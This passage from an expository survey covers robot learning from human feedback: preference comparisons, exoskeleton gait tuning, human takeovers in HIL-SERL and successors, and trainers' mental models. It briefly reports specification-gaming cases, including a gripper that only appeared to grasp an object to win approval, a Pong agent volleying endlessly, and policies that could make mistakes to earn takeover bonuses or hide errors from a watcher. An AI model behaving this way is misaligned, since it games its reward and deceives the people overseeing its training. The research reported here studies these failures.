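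The formula uses only the totals, so one answer can't show which moment of the clip pleased her. As with TAMER's button presses, the model has to learn that from many overlapping examples. The result depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

### Seven hundred answers

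Earlier researchers had learned from preferences in small problems, often with hand-picked features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with deep networks. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared one- to two-second clips. They could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

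With 700 human answers per task, an hour's work or less, the policies came close to those of an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on the benchmark's own reward function. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the eight tasks. Christiano and colleagues also wrote a script that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the script's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions for that task had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

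People sometimes click on the wrong clip. Under the plain formula, a wrong click on a pair whose totals differ by 10 produces a loss of about 10, which can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

Adding up predicted rewards could bring back the positive reward cycles described in the previous section. In these experiments every attempt had the same length, so a robot that reached its goal early did not forfeit later rewards. The researchers chose this for a different reason, which was that ending an attempt when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. They also collected comparisons throughout training, which lets a trainer mark down a bad habit once it appears. When they fitted the reward model only to scripted answers from the start of training, a program playing the video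 game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same volley going endlessly, much like the robot that circles its charging dock.

### Asking fewer questions

Training a robot arm to handle objects takes far more human answers than training a simulated robot to walk. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses two sources of waste. The first is that an untrained policy moves at random, so the earliest clips show nothing worth judging. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before anyone answers a question, and rewards it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. When the trainer starts comparing clips, one may show the arm pushing an object and another the arm waving in the air.

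The second source of waste is discarding old experience. Whenever the reward model changes, the rewards stored with earlier recordings go out of date. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which avoids outdated rewards but is slow. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step under the new model, so it can keep learning from old experience. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted answers matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' updated version of the 2017 method, given at least as many answers, performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

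The researchers also answered questions themselves. One benchmark's reward function had produced a two-legged walker that earned top scores while hopping on one leg, and they used 200 answers to teach it to walk on both.

Even so, PEBBLE needed about 25,000 scripted answers to learn to open a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number by giving the reward model a head start. They trained it on ten earlier tasks, looking for starting weights from which a few small adjustments would fit a new task. If ψ stands for the weights and L for the loss on a set of answers, the adjustment for a new task is:

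ψ′ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ)

Pre-training searches for the ψ that, once adjusted to ψ′, gives the lowest loss across the earlier tasks. A model that has learned from windows and drawers then needs few answers about doors. After each new batch of answers, the software returns to ψ and adjusts it again, using all the trainer's answers about the new task.

This generally matched PEBBLE's performance with a twentieth of the answers, but the reduction applies only to the new task. Pre-training used 1.5 million comparisons (10 tasks with 25 variations each, and 6,000 comparisons per variation), which a script labelled using reward functions that engineers had already written.

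Scripts also gave many of the answers in the tests themselves:

| Work | Task | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Repeated backflips, simulated one-legged robot | The researchers | 900 |
| Lee and colleagues | Backflip, simulated one-legged robot | The researchers | 50 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Opening a drawer, simulated arm | A script | 1,000 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Closing a window, simulated arm | One experienced user | 64 |
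| Hejna and Sadigh | Pushing a block, real arm | A script | 2,000 |

The people in the table were all familiar with robot learning, as were three more users whom Hejna and Sadigh recruited for a simpler reaching task. On that task, performance declined once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. A newcomer's answers might agree less often than that.

Hejna and Sadigh also trained the real arm's policies on scripted answers rather than a person's. They did this in simulation and then transferred the policies to a Franka arm. In two reaching and two pushing tests, the hand or the block ended up on average 5.6 to 18.8 cm from the target. PEBBLE's averages were worse, at 10.5 to 28 cm, but Hejna and Sadigh's method still missed their thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

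### Choosing the pair

Choosing questions carefully also reduces the number needed. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that an answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one reward function among a thousand therefore takes at least ten answers. Most pairs yield much less than a bit, because the software can already predict the likely answer.

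Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different random samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. A more principled measure is the information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward function)]

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the software's prediction of the trainer's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the software had an exact description of what she wanted.

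Suppose the software assigns equal probability to two reward functions. For one pair of clips, both functions predict a 50–50 answer. Her answer would be just as uncertain if the software had the correct function, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For another pair, one function gives a 95% chance that she will choose clip A and the other gives 5%. The first term is again 1, but the second is only 0.29, so her answer provides 0.71 bits of information. Selecting pairs only because the predicted answer is near 50–50, as PEBBLE does by default, can turn up clips that nobody could tell apart. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* criticises an older selection rule that can even pair a recording with itself.

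People can miss small differences between clips, whereas a script can detect a difference of a millimetre. When Hejna and Sadigh showed users pairs of clips that their reward models disagreed about, the two clips often looked identical, so they added a "skip" button and chose more pairs at random. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a method that considers how hard a question is to answer when choosing what to ask, offers an "About Equal" answer and calculates when to stop asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) likewise describes a method that weighs what a correct answer would teach against how confidently a person could give it.

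Choosing pairs cleverly helped Lee and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot but not with simpler bodies, and in some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### The wearer as judge

Some of the clearest results with people and physical hardware come from exoskeletons, where the person giving feedback wears the robot. Atalante, made by Wandercraft, has twelve motorised joints and lets people walk who otherwise couldn't. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, adjusted its step length for three able-bodied wearers. After each of 20 trials, the wearer said whether they preferred that gait to the previous one, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. At the end, each wearer tried the gaits that the software rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three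 ranked them in the same order as the software.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, then tuned six settings at once, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten values for each setting would make a million gaits, too many to keep track of while someone stands waiting. Their algorithm considered only the gaits along a random line through the best one found so far, plus those the wearer had already tried or suggested. It estimated how much she would like each one, with a margin of uncertainty, and drew a random guess from that range to choose the next trial. Early trials included gaits with uncertain estimates, and later trials clustered around the ones she liked.

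Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton walked 30 trials each, in about an hour. Each gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggested changes. The researchers then had each volunteer compare the gait the software had rated best for them with four random ones, without telling them that the test had begun. Four volunteers preferred the software's choice every time, one did so three times out of four, and one only once. That made 20 of 24 comparisons, where guessing would give 12. The software had tuned only six numbers, a far smaller task than training a neural network that reacts to camera images.

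The wearer feels the jolt of each step and the pull of the straps, while a bystander comparing videos of the same gaits could judge only how comfortable the walking looked. Measurements didn't replace the wearer's judgement either. In the 2019 trials, the researchers measured how much energy the wearers used but couldn't infer their preferences from the readings, because the machine does the work of walking. In 2020 they tried to explain the wearers' choices with measures of stability. One measure correctly predicted every choice by two of the volunteers but only 12.5% of the choices by a third, whose preferences fitted the opposite measure perfectly.

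The right judge therefore depends on the quality being judged. For comfort it is the wearer, and able-bodied volunteers may be poor substitutes for the people who will use the machine. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, and someone with little feeling in their legs would also be judging from different sensations. Neither the wearer nor a bystander can judge strain on the motors well. Christiano and colleagues met this limit in simulation. They removed the benchmark's penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because a person watching a clip can't see torques. Training on judgements of such clips doesn't discourage a policy from straining its motors unless the strain shows in the movement. Because people could judge only what they saw, one simulated gripper also earned approval by only appearing to grasp an object.

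*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used even fewer comparisons. People walking on a treadmill chose between two patterns of hip assistance 12 times, and later compared their preferred pattern with a slightly altered version as a check.

### Choices and scores

A trainer could also give each clip a score. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Even when a script supplied the exact true reward of every clip, which removed human inconsistency, a model fitted to those scores did much worse on the robot tasks than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

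Comparisons are also less affected by shifting standards like those in the virtual-dog experiment, because a trainer who compares two clips applies the same standard to both, even if she has become stricter during the day.

Comparisons are a poor record of how much better one clip is than another. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often the answers conflict. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1. If they always pick A, no finite gap fits perfectly, and only the limits that engineers put on the network stop the gap from growing. A trainer will prefer a tidy grasp to a slightly clumsy one as reliably as she prefers a robot that stops to one that hits a child, so her answers don't show that the second difference is much larger.

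Ratings can express that difference, and they make better use of each clip. A mark on a four-point scale carries up to two bits about one clip, while a comparison needs two clips for one bit. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people sort single clips into a few classes and trained the reward model to predict the class. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses only the order of the classes. Its algorithm, R4, ranks clips by predicted reward and penalises the squared difference between those ranks and the human ratings, so nobody has to decide how far "good" is from "very good". Participants reported that rating took little mental effort. That answers one worry about scores, but a trainer's standards may still drift without her noticing.

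### Judges for larger policies

Recent work uses preferences to adjust policies that have already learned to do a task passably by imitating demonstrations. Many of these are diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random numbers in several steps. *FDPP* (2025) collects preferences between pairs of camera images, fits a reward model to them and fine-tunes the diffusion policy by reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, a penalty for straying too far from the original policy keeps the robot able to do its task.

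*RoDiF* (2026) works without a reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred behaviour more probable under the policy and the rejected behaviour less so. This is hard to apply to a diffusion policy, which produces movements through a chain of refinements, so *RoDiF* treats every refinement as a decision in an enlarged Markov decision process. Each preference label rules out some candidate policies. *RoDiF* assumes that some labels are wrong, so it rules policies out cautiously to limit the harm from wrong labels.

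Some researchers are turning to automatic judges for vision-language-action models. *SmoothVLA* (2026) describes good human preferences over robot movements as expensive and slow to collect, and uses software to generate preferences instead, with the aim of making movement smoother. A program can compare thousands of recordings overnight and measure jerks too small for anyone to see. But someone has to write the criteria for its comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues had turned to human judges for tasks where nobody knew how to write such criteria. Smoothness is easy to define, but it is much harder to define what makes a robot polite when it hands someone a knife.

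*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) derives preferences from the moments when a person who is watching a vision-language-action model control a robot takes over the controls.

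## Learning when a person takes over the controls

In a takeover, a person replaces the robot's actions with her own. For example, when the arm reaches past the cup, the trainer grabs a joystick, steers the gripper back and lets go. Papers often call this an intervention. It gives the learning algorithm more information than a button press or a choice between two clips, because it marks when the behaviour became unacceptable and shows an alternative. Much of the recent work on real robots uses takeovers, partly because someone has to stand next to a learning robot anyway to stop it from breaking things.

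Takeovers also produce examples where the policy needs them. Suppose a policy that copies demonstrations makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. Nobody made that mistake in the demonstrations, so the policy has no example of how to recover and may act wrongly for the rest of the attempt. If it never recovered, it would spend an average of about 37 steps of a 100-step task off course, compared with one if it always recovered at once. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for the states that the learner itself reaches. Kelly and colleagues adapted it in *HG-DAgger* (2019) by letting the person decide when to take over and training the policy to copy what she did.

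### HIL-SERL

A policy that only copies corrections can't become much better than the person who makes them. HIL-SERL, which researchers often use as a baseline, therefore combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training has four parts:

1. **Demonstrations.** A person steers the arm through the task, typically about 20 times, with a SpaceMouse, a knob that she can push, pull and twist. The software stores these steps in a demonstration buffer.
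2. **A success classifier.** Engineers train a network to recognise the finished task in camera images. The reward is 1 when it detects success and 0 at every other step, so nobody has to design intermediate rewards.
3. **Off-policy learning.** The policy controls the robot, and its steps go into a second store, the online buffer. "Off-policy" means that the algorithm can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, including a person's. A critic moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's own choice in the next state. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
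4. **Corrections.** When the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, the person takes over with the SpaceMouse. Her steps go into both buffers.

The algorithm stores corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the online buffer, and draws half of every training batch from each. This gives corrections extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the online buffer 40,000, the algorithm uses a corrected step eleven times as often as a step stored only in the online buffer. The task reward still ultimately determines how the critic values a correction, so one that doesn't help complete the task should eventually get a low value.

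Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the system on tasks such as inserting computer memory, assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a car dashboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. They reported near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Compared with imitation learning and earlier reinforcement learning methods, success rates doubled on average and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast.

### Example, penalty or preference

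Suppose the arm drifts left of the cup for two seconds before the trainer takes over and moves it to the right. HG-DAgger treats her movement as an example of what to do in that state. This works well if she is skilled and her movement makes sense on its own. But if she hesitates or overshoots, the policy learns to do that too.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats a takeover as a penalty on the robot's preceding actions. The reward is −1 at the step where the person takes over and 0 at every other step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, an action ten steps before a takeover has a value of −0.82, and one fifty steps before has a value of −0.36. The policy learns to avoid actions that lead to takeovers, whether or not the person's own movements were good, and the method needs no separate reward for the task.

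RLIF depends heavily on what the person notices. If the robot drifts to the left and she overlooks it, the reward is 0, the same as for correct behaviour. Standing still also earns 0 unless she loses patience and takes over. The reward is therefore the same for a policy that has stopped making mistakes and one whose mistakes have become hard to see.

A takeover can also express a preference between two actions in the same state. For example, if the policy was about to move left and the trainer moves right instead, the takeover can be treated as a preference for right over left. This resembles the comparisons that researchers fit with the Bradley-Terry model, except that the robot never carries out the rejected action, so the trainer compares what she wants with what she expects the robot to do. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such preferences can carry information that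 the task reward lacks. They trained a Franka arm to press a bell, which it had to approach from above to avoid tipping it over. Without the preferences, the policy tended to rush in and move sideways near the bell, but with them it came down from above, as the operator had steered it.

### Corrections and experience in π∗0.6

In *π∗0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model of the same name on both human takeovers and the robot's own successes and failures. Such a model is too large to retrain easily after every few movements, so Physical Intelligence collects a batch of attempts, some with corrections, and then updates the model in a procedure called RECAP.

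A separate network first learns to predict, from camera images and the instruction, the score for the rest of an attempt. Each step subtracts 1 and failure subtracts a large penalty, so a high predicted score means success is near. The software then estimates the advantage of each short sequence of actions by checking whether the situation afterwards is better than the network had predicted. It labels sequences with a high advantage "positive" and the rest "negative", but always labels human corrections "positive".

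The model then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its instruction. At run time, the software includes the "positive" label in the instruction. A recording of a clumsy T-shirt fold is still useful, because the model learns to associate the fold with the negative label. A policy that simply copied its data would either learn the clumsy fold or have to be trained without the recording.

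Physical Intelligence reported that robots trained with RECAP folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But it automatically labels people's corrections "positive", on the assumption that people correct robots well.

### Stopping an action before it happens

A person who takes over a robot arm usually reacts to a movement that has already gone wrong. SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) lets her intervene earlier. The robot announces its next action and waits briefly so that she can stop it or choose another. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the action and the algorithm counts it as approved.

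*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compared SPARC with interactive reinforcement learning, in which the teacher rewards or punishes actions after the robot has performed them. Participants taught a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. With SPARC, the robot learned faster and more safely, and the teachers' workload stayed manageable. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the advance warning, because SPARC also let teachers choose the robot's actions directly.

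Announcing actions is practical when each one is recognisable as a unit, such as one of SEED's ready-made skills or picking up a spoon, but not when an arm receives ten small commands a second.

Counting silence as approval saves the teacher work, but it makes the training signal depend on her attention. If she looks away, SPARC's algorithm records whatever the robot does next as approved, whereas TAMER and COACH would learn nothing.

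### How eight people took over

Researchers often test takeover algorithms on a simulated person, typically a program that steps in when the robot chooses a bad action and then acts almost perfectly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated people with real ones. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by HIL-SERL's method. In total, the arm made about 2,000 attempts comprising 200,000 steps, and people controlled it for about 40,000 of those steps.

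The researchers trained a reference policy for each task until it stopped improving, then used its values to grade the actions. Because the policy received a reward only when it succeeded, these values mainly reflect how many steps remain to the goal.

The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What set takeovers apart was recent progress, measured as

V_ref(s_t) − V_ref(s_{t−k})

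or the change in the reference value over the last k steps. People stepped in after this value had levelled off or fallen. By the researchers' own account, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so if the instructions asked for this, they partly explain the result. Progress also predicts individual takeovers poorly. A model that expected a takeover whenever progress dropped below a threshold caught 61% of the moments when people intervened in new data, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A model based on the quality of the robot's current action did worse still, at 45% and 11%.

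People's corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions. The person's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of cases. On average, actions during takeovers implied a path to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for actions in people's demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person took over.

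These figures may make people look worse than they are. The measure rewards speed, so someone who backs the gripper away slowly to avoid a collision gets a lower score. The participants could also only move the gripper in three directions and open or close it, without turning it. But the comparison with demonstrations is harder to dismiss, and it makes sense because a person taking over has to start wherever the robot got stuck, while someone giving a demonstration starts from a position they are ready for.

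Some corrections follow a different plan from the policy's. A person may move the gripper to grasp an object from the left while the policy is learning to grasp it from the right. Either would work, but a policy that imitates both may switch back and forth between them. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that supervisors don't observe the full policy. COACH's trainers have the same difficulty.

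### Learning from imperfect corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed their own algorithm, Q-OIL, to treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus on top of the task reward. If an ordinary critic learned from this bonus, the robot would learn to make mistakes so that a person would take over, much as in a positive reward cycle. At γ = 0.98, a 20-step takeover with a bonus of 0.1 per step would add about 1.6 to the value of the mistake that prompted it, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task.

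Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, uses the target

r_task + r_bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The last term comes from the task critic, whose estimates don't include bonuses, so a bonus raises the value of the corrective action but not the value of the steps before the takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less, and the task reward again determines what the policy learns.

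Four people tested Q-OIL against other methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, and HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted steps. One person then trained a real Franka arm on three tasks. Success rates with Q-OIL were 10 to 50% higher than with the baselines, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to adjust the output of a vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. The arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for a similar method without the bonus. They poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for the other method.

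The preference reading leads to a different safeguard. In OHP-RL, Mo and colleagues store the person's action a_p together with the robot's rejected action a_w. The policy's loss then includes the term

β(s) (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖)

where a is what the policy would do now. Reducing this term pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how hard it pulls. Its target is σ(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, a)), where σ is the logistic function. When the critic rates the person's action above the policy's current choice, the gate opens wider, and once the policy has found something better, it closes a little.

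With a single reward of 1 for success, Q-values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so this comparison sets the gate's target between about 0.27 and 0.73 and can't close the gate fully. In states without a takeover, a separate term pushes the gate towards 0.

OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of tests at pressing the bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. On the same tasks, the rates were 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL, and 64%, 26% and 12% for HG-DAgger. SILRI, which also trains a separate policy to imitate the corrections, reached 66% on the sandbag. Mo and colleagues then tested cruder corrections, in which the operator only moved the arm out of unsafe regions instead of back towards a good path. SILRI dropped to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%, so the gate helped, but the quality of the corrections still mattered.

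Corrections can also distort what the robot learns about its own mistakes. Suppose the arm goes off course, a person takes over and the attempt succeeds. In HIL-SERL, the reward for success spreads back through the whole recording, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.98, a bad move 50 steps before the end may get credit of 0.36. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called PACT. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. If its estimate drops before a takeover, the software flags the steps from the start of the drop until progress resumes or the person steps in.

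PACT then compares the critic's values for the two actions at the takeover:

A_cf = max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0)

If the critic scores the robot's action at 0.4 and the person's at 0.3, PACT subtracts the difference, 0.1, from the learning target of the last flagged step. It subtracts only 0.022 from the target of a step halfway through and 0.005 from that of the first, on the assumption that later steps are more to blame. If the critic scores the person's action at least as high as the robot's, PACT leaves the targets unchanged.

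On five tasks with a Galaxea arm, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Most of the other evidence also supports the diagnosis. Judged by the rewards that followed, HIL-SERL overrated the flagged steps on all five tasks. PACT underrated them, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four tasks. PACT's low ratings aren't necessarily a fault, since a person had earned part of those rewards.

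PACT's weakness is that it assumes the person's action is always the better one. In the *Q-OIL* study, the person's action was better in as few as 51.8% of corrections. When a supervisor steps in too early or steers badly, PACT can lower the value of steps that were fine. Liu and colleagues compared PACT only with HIL-SERL, so their results don't show whether it works better or worse than OHP-RL or Q-OIL when corrections are poor.

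Poor corrections are especially common on humanoids. *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and three universities, describes takeovers of a two-armed humanoid with dexterous hands. A supervisor pauses the policy, and an operator with a VR headset and motion-capture equipment copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or spend time adjusting. When the researchers used HG-DAgger to train the policy to imitate these takeovers, it often hesitated too and performed worse than before on both test tasks.

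ROVE splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator gets oriented, and a recovery stage, once she makes steady progress. It puts a penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so it treats the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling as bad and only the recovery as good. RLIF uses a similar penalty but applies it earlier. Moving ROVE's penalty back to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three attempts out of 20.

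ROVE also trains its value network to weight its estimates toward good outcomes. If half the recordings from some state have a return of −100 and half −500, ordinary regression gives the state a value of −300. ROVE uses expectile regression, which gives errors more weight when the actual return is above the estimate. With a weight of 0.9 for those errors and 0.1 for the others, the value is −140, close to the return from a good recovery. The software then labels the top 30% of action sequences as positive and trains the policy much as π∗0.6 does, except that corrections are labelled positive only if they rank in that top 30%. After three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster.

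### When software takes over

If people tend to step in when progress stalls, software could detect the stall and step in for them. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a system to HIL-SERL. One network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, from 0 to 1. If this estimate has risen by less than about 0.005 per step over the last eight steps, with recent steps counting more, the software overrides the policy. It finds the most similar situation among 120 to 240 stored recoveries, and a recovery policy steers the arm towards the state which that recovery reached. A person can still take over if this fails.

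Deng and colleagues report 8.6% higher success and 57% fewer human interventions than with HIL-SERL. The 8.6% is a relative increase, from 81% to 88% across five tasks. With 20 attempts per task, that is seven more successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be chance. The 57% is the relative drop in the share of steps under human control, from 34.3% to 14.6%. They don't report how many times people took over.

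*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found that UniIntervene succeeded no more often than HIL-SERL on a partly different set of tasks, with both averaging 83.67%. The new version reached 89.67%, with people controlling 0.77% of the training steps. It chooses between the learned policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program built from ready-made movements. It periodically runs the learned policy unassisted to test how good that policy has become.

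A person or software, rather than the learned policy, controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps, and nearly all of that help came from software. Lin and colleagues tried removing the task-specific program on two tasks, and success dropped to zero on both. Some of the human effort has therefore moved from operating the SpaceMouse to preparing programs for each task.

The table compares HIL-SERL with the newer method in four of the 2026 papers. The figures are averages over all tasks.

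| Work | Robot | Tasks | Success: HIL-SERL → new method | Steps under human control: HIL-SERL → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Franka arm | 3 | 50% → 79% | Shown only as curves |
| Liu and colleagues | Galaxea arm | 5 | 58% → 83% | 47% → 32% |
| Deng and colleagues | UR7e arm | 5 | 81% → 88% | 34% → 15% |
| Lin and colleagues | UR7e arm | 5 | 84% → 90% | 54% → 0.8% |

HIL-SERL did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, where its results were near-perfect. The tasks, training times and operators all differed. An operator's habits can change the result a great deal, but Mo and colleagues and Deng and colleagues don't say how many operators they had. When the UR7e arm learned to wipe a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one paper and 63.1% in the other. With UniIntervene, people controlled 10.9% in both, so it reduced human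 control by 64% or 83%, depending on how readily the operator took over with the SpaceMouse in the HIL-SERL run.

These figures don't measure how much supervision the robot needs. A person who never touches the controls may still have watched the whole session. Both automated systems need someone to watch, because the software deals with stalled progress but leaves unsafe situations to a person. If that person steered for 0.77% of steps, she would steer for about 28 seconds in an hour of robot movement. She would spend the rest of the hour waiting for a rare emergency, and supervisors' attention tends to lapse during this kind of work. She would also have had little practice at taking over, and ROVE's operators were clumsy at the start of a takeover even with plenty of practice.

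Automating takeovers also narrows the reasons for them. UniIntervene estimates progress using recordings in which the halfway point of a successful attempt counts as halfway to the goal. An arm that swings past someone's face on its way to the goal would still score well on this measure. So would one that rushes at a bell from the side and rings it. In OHP-RL, the operator's takeovers taught the policy to avoid this, but software that steps in only when progress stalls would not have intervened.

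Judging the policy by watching the robot also becomes harder. Early in UniIntervene++'s training on moving a ring, the two kinds of automated assistance controlled the robot 64% of the time. An onlooker who saw the arm lift the ring neatly couldn't tell whether the policy had learned to do it or the task-specific program was controlling the arm. The software tracks which one is in control, and a display could show this to the supervisor. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested how quickly a supervisor notices a dangerous movement when software handles the routine corrections.

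## What people infer from watching a robot learn

A trainer who praises a robot arm for lowering its gripper towards a cup expects it to grasp the cup next. That expectation comes from her mental model of the robot, which is her idea of what it knows, what it is trying to do and how it learns. Changes in this model also change her feedback. In the virtual-dog study, people rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had walked before. Even an attentive trainer can teach the wrong thing if her mental model is wrong. Knox did this when he didn't realise that the cameras had lost track of Nexi's object.

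### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. The trainer can send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down, and can click on an object to show that the reward is about that object.

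The robot learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and updates it after each step. The algorithm ignores which object the trainer clicked on. Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks only so that they could find out what people meant.

Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded. Their instructions said they could give feedback but couldn't tell the robot what to do, yet many tried to direct it anyway. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object the robot had just used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 praised the bowl or tray when it was empty on the shelf and the robot was facing the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf gives trainers nothing to reward, so the praise must have meant "use this next". The algorithm applied the praise to what had already happened, so if the robot had just put down the spoon, it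 learned that putting down the spoon was good.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still behaving badly, so its improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Some trainers said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on punishment because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it and seemed to be ignoring them.

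Some of the trainers' ideas about the robot became more accurate with practice. Many correctly noticed that clicking on objects made no difference, and stopped doing it. Many also described the robot as improving in sudden jumps. Q-learning does look like this from outside, because the robot explores fairly randomly during an attempt and the benefit appears only when it starts again. Once people realised that their feedback was working, they gave more of it, and rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although a Q-learner benefits more from early rewards. These trainers may have been unusually quick to work this out, because their mean rating of their own experience with machine learning was 3.7 out of 7, which Thomaz and colleagues considered above average for the public.

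For the next version of the game, Thomaz and colleagues designed a separate guidance channel, in which right-clicking an object would make the robot try to use that object next. They also planned to have the robot look back and forth between objects when several actions seemed equally good, and expected trainers to give more rewards when it looked undecided.

Later evidence suggests that people prefer to be able to recommend actions. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) recruited 20 people with no background in machine learning. Ten judged a simulated learner's last action and ten recommended its next one. Those who recommended actions gave more accurate advice, gave more of it per attempt and were willing to help for longer. A recommendation also carries more information. Choosing one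 of eight actions gives the learner log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while "right" or "wrong" gives it one. But the adviser has to know the right action in advance, whereas people can often judge results they couldn't have produced themselves.

### Praise as a message

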